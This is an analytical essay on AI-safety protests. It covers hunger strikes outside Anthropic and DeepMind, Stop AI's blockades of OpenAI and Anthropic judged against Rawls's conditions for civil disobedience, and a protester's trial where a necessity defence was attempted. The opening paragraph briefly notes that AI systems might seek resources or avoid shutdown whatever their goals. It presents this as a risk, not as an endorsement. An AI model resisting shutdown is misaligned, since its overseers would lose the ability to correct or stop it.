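The warning to customers was also his strongest demand. It would explain why AI systems might seek resources or avoid a shutdown whatever their goals, and it would mention the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic had already warned investors about existential risk in its prospectus, so it could hardly call a similar warning to customers baseless. The company could reasonably object to the wording, and it would have an obvious commercial reason to refuse.

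A second protester, Sky Parker, joined Callender for a planned four-day fast. On Thanksgiving, several supporters sat with Callender around a table set with empty plates. Anthropic did not immediately answer Davis's request for comment. Callender was still there on 2 December, his tenth day, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026).

### What a hunger strike can prove

Predicting extinction takes little effort, so listeners may wonder whether the speaker believes it. Economists use the term "costly signal" for an action that is convincing because it would be too burdensome for someone who didn't mean it. In Michael Spence's 1973 model, employers learn something from a job applicant's degree even if the course taught nothing useful, because weaker candidates find a degree harder to get.

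A hunger strike works slightly differently, because hunger is about as unpleasant for a fraud as for a believer. Someone who weighs the hardship of a protest against what it might achieve will take part only if the possible result matters more to them than the hardship. Onlookers therefore learn little about a protester from an afternoon's march, which is easy, but they can infer from a month without food that the striker cares a great deal about something.

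A hunger striker may care about preventing extinction, but may also want attention or the respect of other activists. Even perfect proof of sincerity would be little evidence that the striker is right. An engineer might think it equally likely that Reichstadter is sincere or posing, and that a sincere person is ten times as likely as a poser to fast for a month. After the fast, the engineer should put the odds of sincerity at ten to one, but their estimate of the danger from AI might not change at all, because people have also starved themselves for beliefs that were wrong.

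A hunger strike is most useful for persuading people who doubt that anyone sincerely fears AI. One marcher in London in February 2026 thought talk of extinction was industry hype, and might have reconsidered after seeing someone with nothing to sell go hungry over it. A hunger strike is less likely to persuade Anthropic's staff, because many of them already know the fear is genuine and some share it. They want to know whether stopping development would help, and a fast provides no evidence about that.

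The signal is also perverse in that it becomes stronger as the fast becomes more dangerous. Organisers who rely on it will be tempted to admire whoever takes the greatest risk. Trazzi set a better example by stopping when doctors told him to.

### Does the company have to care?

The other theory of a hunger strike is that it puts moral pressure on whoever could end it. Gandhi thought a person could fast only against someone who loved them, never against a tyrant. In early medieval Ireland, someone with a claim against a powerful man could fast outside his house, and the law penalised him if he ignored it. In both cases the target had a reason to respond, either affection or a rule that everybody knew.

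Prisoners on hunger strike have a different kind of leverage, because their jailers are responsible for keeping them alive. When nearly 2,500 migrants in US immigration detention went on hunger strike between March and July 2020, officials didn't always give in, and they force-fed some of the strikers, but they couldn't ignore them. Anthropic and DeepMind could ignore the hunger strikers protesting against them, because those strikers were free to go home and the companies had no legal duty to look after them.

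Critics who shared the strikers' fears argued that a company can wait out a striker who isn't willing to die. Even if the striker is willing, they said, the company has little reason to change its strategy, and the movement may lose someone who could have helped it for decades. A company that gives in also has to expect more strikes. Callender had already said that if Anthropic put up the warning, he would take the same demand to OpenAI.

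The dilemma is a good objection to a hunger strike used as an ultimatum, and Reichstadter's promise to continue until he got a meeting came close to being one. It is a weaker objection to Trazzi's strike. Trazzi wanted to support Reichstadter, encourage others to act and start conversations with DeepMind's staff, and he could do all of this without risking his life. Hassabis would also have given up very little by meeting Trazzi's demand, so a refusal would have been harder to explain.

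Trazzi thinks the pressure eventually worked. In January 2026 he released a 22-minute documentary, which he offered as his reply to a sceptic in a post about it, *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*. A couple of weeks later, Hassabis said at Davos that he would support a pause if everyone else paused. In *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*, Trazzi calls this the film's main impact. He assumes that people at DeepMind watched the film, because friends there had sent him many comments about it, and that this either put pressure on Hassabis or led to the question at Davos.

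The second possibility is more plausible, since the interviewer's question closely resembled Trazzi's demand. But it's also a natural question to ask someone who says he would like AI to develop more slowly. Comments from friends show that some employees saw the film, but they don't show that Hassabis felt pressured by it.

### Harm to strikers and imitators

A long fast can kill. The body breaks down its own muscle, including heart muscle, and changes in the blood's mineral levels can cause the heart to fail. A lack of vitamins can permanently damage the brain, and eating again after a long fast can also be fatal. People can't reliably judge the danger from how they feel. During his strike, Trazzi wrote that he thought the fasts were relatively safe given how short they had been, but he fainted within days.

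Some critics considered Reichstadter's strike closer to self-harm than to protest. One wanted posts about it made less visible, fearing that others would copy him to get the same attention. That fear was reasonable. Trazzi followed Reichstadter, Sheremet followed Trazzi, and Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who visited Reichstadter outside Anthropic, told The San Francisco Standard that she might start her own fast. Strikers see this as success because they want to get others to act, which makes it more important to ask who is likely to follow them.

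People who believe that everyone they love may soon die are often under great strain. Kirchner is not reported to have gone on hunger strike, but Morgan describes how the thought of AI harming his sister consumed him before he disappeared. Stop AI has since taken advice from members of Extinction Rebellion on how activists can look after one another. In Morgan's article, Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the group's leaders, still names a hunger strike as one way people could stand up to the companies.

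Defenders of hunger strikes reply that adults may risk their own health for a cause, and that the sacrifice would be small if it made extinction even slightly less likely. But strikers can only guess whether their certain harm will have that effect, and fear and exhaustion make it harder to judge. Medical advice and limits agreed beforehand reduce the danger, but they don't help strikers predict whether the strike will work.

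### Coercion and publicity

Another complaint is that hunger strikers use suffering to try to get what they couldn't get by argument, and cast the other side as a villain for refusing. Trazzi denied treating Hassabis as a villain and said his own request was reasonable. Callender was more open about using Anthropic's reputation against it. He said, "It would be bad press for Anthropic if I had to go 40+ days" (Ferreira, 2026, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*).

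The hunger strikes certainly put pressure on both companies, but calling them coercion seems too strong, since the companies could ignore the strikers and did. The complaint of coercion would be more serious if hunger strikes worked. A company that changed its safety policy whenever someone stopped eating would be rewarding determination, which people who want faster AI development can also show.

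Critics also expected the strikes to reach only people who were already convinced, but The Telegraph and Le Monde covered them, and most of those papers' readers are not AI safety campaigners. The strikes also reached a 28-year-old student who passed Google every day and told Waite that he had never seen anyone protest there. He found the strike "really shocking and interesting".

It is unclear how much audiences took in. Trazzi's film, which cost about $13,500 to make, had 87,000 views and 2,600 hours of watch time, an average of less than two minutes per view. At least one report also changed Callender's message. InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on another website's account, mentioned that Anthropic employees had been sympathetic when he talked to them. But it reversed his remark about bad press,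 saying he didn't want to go beyond 40 days because he wanted to spare Anthropic negative publicity.

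## The case for civil disobedience

Anthropic and Google DeepMind could ignore the hunger strikers on the pavement, but a company has to respond when people block its front door. Stop AI has used blockades for roughly that reason, and its members expected the police to arrest them. Philosophers have argued for decades about when protesters in a democracy may break the law. Their tests weren't designed for AI companies but help separate the better arguments for these blockades from the worse ones.

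### When may protesters break the law?

The most widely accepted account comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, he describes civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or government policy. Protesters act openly, give fair notice and accept the legal consequences. By paying that price they convince the majority that they're sincere and that they still respect the legal system as a whole. Rawls had in mind a society that is nearly just but contains some serious injustices. In such a society, he thought protesters should normally meet three conditions:

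- They are protesting against a substantial and clear injustice, such as a law that denies a minority the vote. Rawls excluded most disputes about economic policy, because these depend on complicated facts about which reasonable people disagree.
- They have already appealed to the majority by lawful means and got nowhere. They needn't have tried every lawful means, and in extreme cases they may not have to try any.
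- They hold back if so many groups with equally good grounds want to break the law that together they would cause serious disorder.

Martin Luther King Jr.'s *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963) lists four steps in a nonviolent campaign: collecting the facts to find out whether there is an injustice, negotiation, "self-purification" and direct action. For self-purification, King and his colleagues ran workshops where volunteers prepared for what might happen to them by asking themselves whether they could take blows without hitting back.

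Rosa Parks broke the rule she objected to when she refused to give up her bus seat. AI protesters can't do the same, since no law orders them to build AI. Instead, they break laws they don't object to, such as the law against trespass. Philosophers call this indirect civil disobedience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, most of them accept it because some injustices don't come with a law that protesters can break. Police brutality, for example, isn't a law that its opponents can disobey. Rawls mentions trespass and traffic laws as ones that protesters might break to present their case.

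The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee defended indirect action in a climate protest case, arguing in *Expert Report for R. v. Breen* (2023) that direct action is sometimes impossible or unconscionable. She thought that a restrained, conscientious breach of the law, undertaken as a last resort to reduce specific effects of the climate crisis, could have as good a claim to vindication as Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat.

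A practical drawback of indirect civil disobedience is that protesters have to explain separately what they object to. Anyone who saw Parks arrested could work out what was wrong with the law, but a chain on an office door might equally be part of a pay dispute.

Other critics think Rawls defined civil disobedience too narrowly. His definition is mostly about governments, whereas *Civil Disobedience and Conscientious Objection* includes protest against "nongovernmental practices", which would cover a company's research. Some reject his requirement of fair notice, because police who know about a planned trespass can prevent it.

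Candice Delmas goes further in her book *A Duty to Resist*, arguing that people can have a duty to resist injustice and that "uncivil" methods, such as acting in secret or evading punishment, are sometimes justified. One of her arguments starts from the ordinary duty to rescue someone in serious danger when the burden on the rescuer is reasonable. Bertram (2018), in *A superb new book on the duty of resistance*, contrasts her work with the standard view, which assumes a nearly just society.

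That argument will appeal to anyone who thinks all of humanity is in danger. But the duty to rescue applies only when the rescuer has some chance of succeeding, so it gives nobody a reason to join a blockade that does nothing to reduce the danger.

### Stop AI's reasoning

Stop AI's argument for civil disobedience starts from its members' belief that the danger is close. In November 2025, Wynd Kaufmyn told reporters that the group saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. She asked them what they would do if they believed the same.

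A year earlier, Stop AI had put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction above 99%, arguing that nobody can prove such a system will never pursue a goal fatal to people. The lack of such a proof is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make disaster nearly certain. The figure also applied to the long run, so it didn't support the claim that the danger was imminent. One of the group's organisers thought the idea of AGI within a year made no sense.

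The group also believes that lawful methods are too slow. People worried about AI had mostly worked with companies, research centres and governments, and tended to be cautious about campaigning because they wanted officials to take them seriously. Guido Reichstadter, by contrast, spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington in 2022 to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, and told his followers that "civil resistance works", Morgan writes. PauseAI didn't allow that approach, so he and Sam Kirchner founded Stop AI.

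Stop AI's website says that nonviolent movements can reach their goals quickly "when a large enough group of people cooperate". In 2024, it also made the much less plausible claim that a small group could easily stop the development of AGI by repeatedly blocking offices and data centres. An organiser who announced the plan was more modest, describing a small blockade as a way to be a persistent nuisance to OpenAI while many other communities worked to restrict AI companies' data and hardware.

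The same organiser cited two precedents, the climate group Just Stop Oil and the 1963 Children's March in Birmingham, Alabama. Neither fits very well. The Birmingham march wasn't small, since more than a thousand students joined on its first day. Just Stop Oil was small, and the British government elected in 2024 adopted its demand for no new oil and gas licences, but the governing party had its own reasons for that policy.

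Supporters also argue that arrests and trials help the message reach more people than a rally would. Kirchner and Reichstadter planned to block OpenAI's gate, get arrested and come back after each release until a court kept them in custody. At trial they would plead necessity, the defence that they broke the law to prevent a greater and imminent harm. If they won, they hoped to be free to keep blocking doors. Reichstadter later said the blockades had drawn attention around the world.

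That part of the argument is the most persuasive, because it holds even if four or five people can't stop a company's research. But it only works if the public hears about AI rather than about the arrests.

### Blocking OpenAI

Stop AI's published notice for its first trial date lists three blockades in 2024. The table adds the two later ones in San Francisco.

| Date | What protesters blocked | When |
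|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | The road in front of OpenAI's office on Third Street | A Thursday |
| 24 September 2024 | The entrance to OpenAI's office on Florida Street | A Tuesday |
| 21 October 2024 | The same entrance, with a sit-in announced for noon | A Monday |
| 22 February 2025 | The front door of OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street, with a chain and lock | A Saturday |
| 19 November 2026 | The lobby doors of Anthropic's headquarters on Howard Street | A Thursday, from about noon to 2:30 pm |

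It isn't clear how long the 2024 blockades lasted or how many employees they delayed. All three took place on weekdays, so they could at least get in people's way. The first would also have held up drivers who had nothing to do with OpenAI, which makes it harder to defend than blocking an office entrance.

Stop AI invited people to "a legal protest" from 2 to 4 pm on 22 February 2025, partly to demand a federal investigation into the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. The medical examiner had ruled his death a suicide, but the protesters doubted this. About 35 people came, according to Golden Gate Xpress' *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji*. Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported that the group had said beforehand that at least six people would risk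 arrest by sitting in front of the doors. Most of the crowd could therefore attend without breaking the law, though people who had read only the invitation might not have expected anyone to risk arrest.

Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that they were going to lock the doors. Reichstadter said people had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives, then put a steel chain through the door handles and locked it. He, Kaufmyn and others sat down in front.

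OpenAI called 911. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, and the police issued citations and cut the chain.

The protest probably did little to obstruct OpenAI's work, since its offices were closed on Saturdays, according to KQED. A few people may have been working inside, but the protest seems to have taken up more of the security guards' and police officers' time than the researchers'. Kirchner had told the crowd that they would "try to prevent them from building that AGI system", but chaining a closed office for part of an afternoon couldn't do that.

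The chain made more sense as a symbol, suggesting that the company should close. The protest was on a Saturday, when few people needed to get in, which was considerate if the aim was to communicate. The law gives less weight to the difference between symbolic and practical obstruction, and a jury later convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business.

Chaining the doors was less considerate than the sit-in, because people sitting in a doorway can stand up if there's a fire, whereas a locked chain stays in place until somebody finds the key or a bolt cutter. Protesters who want only a symbolic gesture could leave the doors unlocked.

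The officers had offered the protesters the pavement a few feet away, where they could have said the same things without breaking any law. By staying where they were, the protesters got the arrests and trial that the plan called for.

### Outside Anthropic, 19 November 2026

On the day Anthropic went public, protesters blocked the entrance to its headquarters alongside a much larger rally. Dozens of people sat or stood in the doorway from around noon, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). Private security guards failed to persuade them to leave, and they held the entrance for around two and a half hours, until the police made arrests at about 2:30 pm.

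Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, one of the people in the doorway, had visited Reichstadter during his hunger strike the year before. She said that Anthropic was the closest to recursive self-improvement and that protesters had to act "at the location of the crime". Police handcuffed about four people, including Reichstadter, and dragged at least one away while the rest of the crowd chanted. A police lieutenant told Pho that the four would get a ticket and a court date and then be released. Officers then lined up in front of the door, and Stop AI members kept walking round the building with their signs.

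The blockade mainly affected employees and visitors who wanted to use the front doors. There's no sign that Anthropic's research or its share sale suffered. Shares had already begun trading in New York, despite another blockade there. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that at least four people rushed to block the front door of Nasdaq's building in Times Square. Their group, Stop Funding Billionaires, mainly objected that pension funds would be left with the losses if AI shares collapsed. Protesters there also condemned Anthropic's military and surveillance work. The blockades on the two coasts took place on the same day, but for largely different reasons.

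The San Francisco figures allow a rough estimate of what it would take to close an office rather than interrupt its work. If the police arrest four people every two and a half hours, blocking one entrance for a ten-hour day takes 16 arrests, or 80 in a working week. The protesters could return soon after getting their tickets, but a judge might order them to stay away, and Anthropic's staff could work from home. A group as small as Stop AI could keep this up for a few days at most.

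### The blockades against Rawls's conditions

The blockades fit much of Rawls's definition. The protesters acted in public, hurt nobody and waited for the police. They announced the day and hour of the October 2024 sit-in beforehand. A defendant can plead not guilty and still accept the legal consequences, since asking a court for an acquittal is consistent with respecting its authority.

Reichstadter's later conduct is a harder case. In December 2025 he returned to OpenAI's headquarters, allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away, and went to jail. He had announced the protest on social media the day before, so he wasn't trying to escape punishment. King had also gone to jail in Birmingham for defying a court order against marching.

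Rawls says that civil disobedience may warn and admonish but "is not itself a threat", and he distinguishes it from obstruction. An afternoon's blockade can be seen as a dramatic way to address the public, but a plan to block doors until a company can't work is coercion. Stop AI has argued for both tactics at different times.

King came to think that appeals to conscience needed "some form of constructive coercive power" behind them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But Brownlee, who is more permissive than Rawls in other ways, holds that civil disobedience should persuade and not coerce.

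The hardest of Rawls's conditions to meet is that the injustice must be clear. Extinction would be worse than any injustice he discussed, but it isn't clear that AI will cause it. Whether it will depends on complicated facts about which informed people disagree, and Rawls thought such questions were best left to ordinary politics.

Stop AI's best answer is that imposing the risk is itself unjust, whether or not the disaster happens. Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley, said in February 2026 that governments were letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Someone who points a revolver with one bullet at a stranger wrongs them even if the chamber turns out to be empty. The companies have also warned of the risk themselves, which makes it easier to establish. But every driver imposes some risk of death on strangers, and we don't treat that as grounds for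 a blockade. Stop AI therefore has to show that the risk from AI is large, so it can't avoid the factual dispute.

The early blockades are also hard to justify as a last resort. The first protests against frontier AI had taken place only 16 months earlier. When Stop AI blocked the road and then the entrance in September 2024, California's legislature had passed SB 1047, a bill requiring safety precautions from developers of the largest models, and the governor had not yet decided whether to sign it. He vetoed it on 29 September. Stop AI might reply that the bill was irrelevant because it would not have banned AGI. But lawful campaigning was clearly still possible, and other people were making progress with it.

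By November 2026 the protesters had a stronger case. Governments had held several summits without producing a treaty, and on the day of the Anthropic blockade President Trump rejected global AI rules. But California legislators would introduce a moratorium bill within weeks. Rawls would allow protesters to skip lawful means in a sufficiently extreme case, and extinction within three years would surely count, but the argument then depends again on whether the forecast is right.

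The condition about restraint is easy to meet, because a few dozen people protesting on a few days don't threaten public order, even if climate and peace campaigners do the same.

Kaufmyn might say that Rawls's test doesn't apply. She told Morgan that "we have corporations running the world", which doesn't describe the nearly just society that the test assumes. Rawls accepted that people facing a thoroughly unjust system could go beyond civil disobedience. But to make this argument, Stop AI would have to persuade the public of a sweeping claim about American democracy as well as one about AI.

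Another weakness is that Stop AI took some of King's steps in the wrong order. Reichstadter asked Anthropic's chief executive for a meeting in September 2025, nearly a year after the first blockades, though those had been at another company. Stop AI also took Extinction Rebellion's advice on activists' welfare only after expelling Kirchner, whereas King's volunteers had asked before their campaign began what it might do to them.

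### Why do so few people who expect catastrophe break the law?

If someone believes AI may soon kill everyone, even a slight chance of preventing it seems worth a night in jail, but hardly anyone has gone to jail for this cause. In an article on 2 December 2026, Pho pointed to the gap between AI safety advocates' urgency and their openness to drastic measures. The gap has several explanations other than insincerity, and more than one can apply to the same person, so some critics are too quick to conclude that the advocates don't really believe what they say.

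The most reasonable objection to blockades is doubt that they work. Opponents in the AI safety community have worried that blockades would turn engineers against safety work, divide the public along party lines and make the whole subject look silly. If a blockade would either reduce the danger or increase it by the same amount, it helps on average only when the chance of reducing it is above 50%. Higher stakes don't change this threshold, because they increase the possible benefit and the possible harm equally. Someone who is very afraid of AI may therefore still be very reluctant to join a blockade.

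A related worry is that the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic. If 100 people each consider organising a blockade that would do harm, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help, the chance that at least one goes ahead is over 99%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse, and recommended that people in this position give weight to the fact that others have held back. That's sensible advice for individuals, although a community that followed it too strictly would never try anything new.

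Fear for reputation probably matters most to professionals. Leicht worries that researchers will be blamed for what protesters do, and this worry applies most strongly to lawbreaking. A researcher who briefs legislators has more to lose from an arrest than a retired teacher does. When Stop AI announced its October 2024 blockade, one sympathetic reader warned that the 99% figure would make the group easy to dismiss. But reputation is a weaker excuse for people with shorter forecasts, because someone who expects extinction in two years has little reason to save credibility for later.

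Ties to the companies are another explanation. Many people who worry about AI work at Anthropic or have friends there, and critics say this has shielded the company from criticism. Employees may also have signed agreements that limit what they can say. These ties probably have some influence. But the millions of worried people with no connection to an AI company don't blockade anything either, so the ties can explain only the inaction of a small, though unusually well-informed, group.

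Some people object to civil disobedience on democratic grounds, because they want an elected government to decide how much risk is acceptable, not a few dozen people closing a building. At the November rally, Jeffrey Ladish of the research group Palisade said the next step was for governments to intervene. Stop AI can reply that it's on the side of the majority, since it cited a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligent AI. However, a poll has no legal force, and Stop AI's own organiser admitted that clicking a poll response takes little commitment.

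Uncertainty about the risk is a weaker reason to hold back from civil disobedience than it seems, because even a 10% chance of extinction would justify going to a great deal of trouble. Uncertainty about timing is a stronger reason, because someone who thinks the danger is 15 years away can reasonably wait to see whether lawful methods succeed. People also disagree about what to ask for. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, describes colleagues who worry a lot about over-regulation, and others who treat the public as a "wild and crazy god" that it would be dangerous to wake. She thinks both fears are greatly exaggerated compared with the danger of doing too little.

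Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, writes that there is probably little time left to slow AI down and that too few people are acting on that. Objections to lawbreaking can't explain the low turnout at lawful marches. Many people probably just dislike protesting, as Holly Elmore suggested, or don't expect any protest to help.

The backgrounds of the people who risk arrest also support this. Reichstadter had protested about climate and abortion, and Kaufmyn met him and Kirchner at a pro-Palestinian demonstration. Sorgen was also an experienced activist. In this tiny sample, a history of activism seems to predict who will risk arrest at least as well as fear of AI does.

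The number of protesters also matters. Someone who would join a thousand people in a sit-in may reasonably refuse to be one of four, because the personal consequences are similar and the likely effect is far smaller. Police in Birmingham arrested so many young marchers that the jails ran out of room, while police in San Francisco cleared the doorway with about four arrests.

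## The OpenAI blockades in court

Stop AI's members wanted their arrests outside OpenAI to lead to a trial, where a jury would have to think about whether AI could kill everyone. In June 2026 a San Francisco jury tried one of the three defendants, Wynd Kaufmyn, and convicted her.

### From the arrests to the verdict

Prosecutors charged Sam Kirchner, Guido Reichstadter and Kaufmyn with trespassing and other misdemeanours over protests that began in 2024. KQED reported that all three readily admitted stopping OpenAI from doing business and went to court to publicise their cause rather than to prove their innocence. A judge ordered Reichstadter to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

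In November 2025 a member of the defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena, an order to testify, while Altman was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Altman's lawyers asked the court to cancel it. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge. Kirchner did not appear that day, so Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest.

The hearing ended with a new trial date of 5 December, according to Levy's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*. Police arrested Reichstadter at OpenAI the day before, and he was in jail without bond when the court postponed the trial again, to 29 January. The court quashed the subpoena for Altman in December.

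The trial opened in June 2026 with Kaufmyn as the only defendant. She faced up to a year in jail but guessed that she would get about 30 days, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. On 9 June, the San Francisco District Attorney announced that the jury had found her guilty on four counts, all for the chaining of the doors on 22 February 2025.

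| Offence | What it covers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Interfering with a business | Obstructing a business that is open to the public and refusing to leave | Guilty, but the judge apparently dismissed this count |
| Trespass with intent to interfere with a business | Entering land in order to obstruct lawful business there | Guilty |
| Unlawful assembly | Gathering to do something illegal, or to do something legal in a violent or tumultuous way | Guilty |
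| Refusing to disperse | Staying at a riot or an unlawful assembly after a lawful warning | Guilty |

Prosecutors call the last offence refusal to disperse at a riot, but it doesn't require a riot. Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, told Gazetteer SF that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the "business interference charge" because of First Amendment problems. Two of the counts could fit that description. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) lists convictions on the last three counts in the table, so he probably dismissed the first, which has an exception for constitutionally protected activity.

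### The sentence and the other two defendants

Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail. She had to serve only seven, because each day in custody earned her two days' credit. He also ordered her to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan said they would challenge the stay-away order. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to appeal a misdemeanour conviction, but there has been no report that Kaufmyn appealed.

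Kaufmyn began her sentence on 14 August. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) said she was believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. Reichstadter had already spent time in the same county's jail while awaiting trial, so Kaufmyn seems to be the first person sentenced to jail for one.

Reichstadter was free by June and spoke outside Kaufmyn's trial. Gazetteer SF called Kaufmyn the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco, so Reichstadter had not yet been tried there, and no outcome in his case has been reported since. Kirchner was still missing in June. A warrant like his normally stays in force until the defendant appears or the police find him, so his case is presumably still open.

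### What a necessity defence requires

Kaufmyn planned to plead necessity. Judges usually illustrate this defence with emergencies, such as stealing food to avoid starving. *People v. Hsiung*, which the California Court of Appeal issued on 30 April 2026, is a guide to how the state's courts treat protesters who plead it. A jury had convicted Wayne Hsiung, a co-founder of the animal-rights group Direct Action Everywhere, over mass trespasses at two poultry farms.

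California's standard jury instruction requires the defendant to prove six things:

- They acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to themselves or someone else.
- They had no adequate legal alternative.
- Their acts did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided.
- They actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
- A reasonable person would have believed this too.
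- They did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

A judge can keep the defence from the jury if the defendant lacks substantial evidence for any one of these.

Proving an emergency would be very hard for Stop AI. Extinction is clearly a significant harm, but the harm must also be imminent, and even Kaufmyn's forecast of extinction was measured in years. The Hsiung judges also treated careful planning as evidence against an emergency. Hsiung's group had consulted lawyers, hired a veterinarian and trained teams of activists, and Stop AI had planned its February protest in advance too.

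The judges' reasoning for this rule makes more sense together with the requirement that the defendant had no legal alternative, because someone with time to plan a blockade also has time to try something lawful. On its own, the rule seems odd, since a danger can be urgent even if people have known about it for months.

Stop AI could argue that it had few official channels. The judges faulted Hsiung for not filing a sworn complaint with a magistrate, as California's animal cruelty law allows. No equivalent procedure exists for a citizen who thinks a company is training a dangerous model. But courts often count political campaigning as an alternative, even when it is slow. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled that necessity can never excuse indirect civil disobedience, because protesters can always petition Congress. That ruling doesn't bind California's own courts,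 but it covers almost exactly what Stop AI did. The protesters could also have demonstrated lawfully on the pavement, which police had offered them.

Other parts of the test favour Stop AI. The blockade created little danger, although a locked exit could have been dangerous in a fire. Kaufmyn's willingness to go to jail is good evidence that she meant what she said. None of the three defendants had helped to build OpenAI's models.

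Whether her belief was reasonable is a harder question. Kaufmyn could cite expert warnings and Altman's own remark that the worst case would be "lights out for all of us" as evidence that AI is dangerous. But under the instruction, jurors must decide whether the *act* seemed necessary to prevent the harm. A juror could agree that AI might kill everyone and still think it unreasonable to expect a chain on a closed office to prevent that.

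Stop AI might answer that a blockade's expected benefit justifies it. If a blockade reduced the chance of extinction by even one in a hundred million, it would save an average of 80 lives out of 8 billion, which would far outweigh an afternoon's inconvenience. But nobody can measure a change that small, and if courts accepted such arguments, anyone who feared a large enough disaster could break minor laws whenever they liked.

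### Why some climate protesters have done better

Climate defendants have sometimes persuaded judges and jurors. Vachon and Hamilton (2024), in *The Climate Necessity Defense*, describe a protester in Washington State who broke into a pipeline facility and turned off a valve, stopping the flow of oil from Canada's tar sands. An appeals court ruled that he could argue necessity to a jury. In Boston, prosecutors reduced the charges against 13 people who had blocked a gas pipeline to a civil offence, and the judge found them not responsible because of necessity. In Oregon, protesters built a garden across railway tracks leading to an oil terminal. Five jurors voted to acquit and one to convict, so the trial ended without a verdict.

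Vachon and Hamilton (Hamilton worked on the Boston case) argue that the defence fits better when protesters interfere directly with the source of the harm. Courts are less sympathetic when the aim is publicity. They cite a 1982 case in the District of Columbia, in which activists opened cathedral doors to shelter homeless people for the night. The court accepted that sleeping outside in winter was a serious evil but said the protesters had acted to draw attention to it rather than as a last resort to avoid an immediate harm.

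Stop AI's Saturday blockade was closer to the cathedral protest than to the pipeline valve. Switching off computers that are training a model would be closer to the valve, but it would probably bring much heavier charges. It also wouldn't solve the problem of timing, because the extinction Stop AI fears depends on systems that don't exist yet, whereas burning oil is already warming the planet.

Stop AI also faces less favourable precedents in California than it would in Washington State. In 2021 Washington's supreme court allowed a pastor who had blocked trains carrying coal and oil to plead necessity. The Hsiung judges said they disagreed with that ruling to the extent that it conflicted with California precedent. They relied instead on cases from the 1980s in which anti-nuclear protesters had lost. Begert was lenient compared with the sentences Milkes lists in one of those cases, *People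 v. Weber*, which ran from 90 days with 78 suspended to six months with only one day suspended.

In England, too, an early acquittal has not guaranteed later ones. In 2008 a jury acquitted activists who had painted the prime minister's name on a coal plant. In September 2026 two men faced trial for spraying orange paint on an Oxford University building. The judge ruled out their main defences beforehand and suggested he could suspend their sentences if they pleaded guilty, according to Just Stop Oil (2026). They received suspended sentences.

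The next court test for AI protesters may come in Washington, DC. *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that police there arrested 13 people for unlawful entry after student activists occupied a building that housed an OpenAI lobbying office. The activists' complaints included jobs and water use, which would be even harder to present as emergencies. The local courts also have the cathedral case as a precedent.

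### An honest mistake about the law

Hsiung lost his necessity argument but got two of his three convictions reversed. At trial he had also wanted to argue that he honestly believed necessity made his actions lawful. The judge excluded this, reasoning that evidence about the necessity defence was irrelevant if the defence didn't apply. The California Court of Appeal disagreed for some of the charges.

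The reason is the distinction between crimes of general intent and crimes of specific intent. For a crime of general intent, such as refusing to leave private property, prosecutors only have to prove that the defendant meant to do the act, and a mistake about the law is no excuse. A crime of specific intent, such as conspiracy or trespass with intent to interfere with a business, requires a further purpose. An honest mistake about the law can show that the defendant lacked that purpose.

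Prosecutors objected that Hsiung couldn't have believed both that his conduct was lawful and that he had to break the law. The judges called this logic flawed. A person can know that trespass is a crime and honestly believe that the law excuses it on a particular occasion, just as someone can know that assault is illegal and believe they are acting in self-defence. The court therefore reversed Hsiung's convictions for conspiracy and for trespass with intent to interfere with a business, but upheld his conviction for refusing to leave.

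This matters to Stop AI because Kaufmyn's jury convicted her of the same offense, business trespass. Under the Hsiung court's reasoning, jurors could reject the necessity defense and still acquit a defendant who sincerely believed it applied. They might also hear evidence about the danger of AI, because it could help explain that belief.

The belief has to be about the law, though, and held in good faith. Someone who thinks an act is illegal but right is still guilty. The protesters' words at the door could support either reading. Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" as he locked the door, which sounds like a legal belief. But Kirchner had just invited the crowd to join an "act of civil disobedience", which suggests he thought it was illegal.

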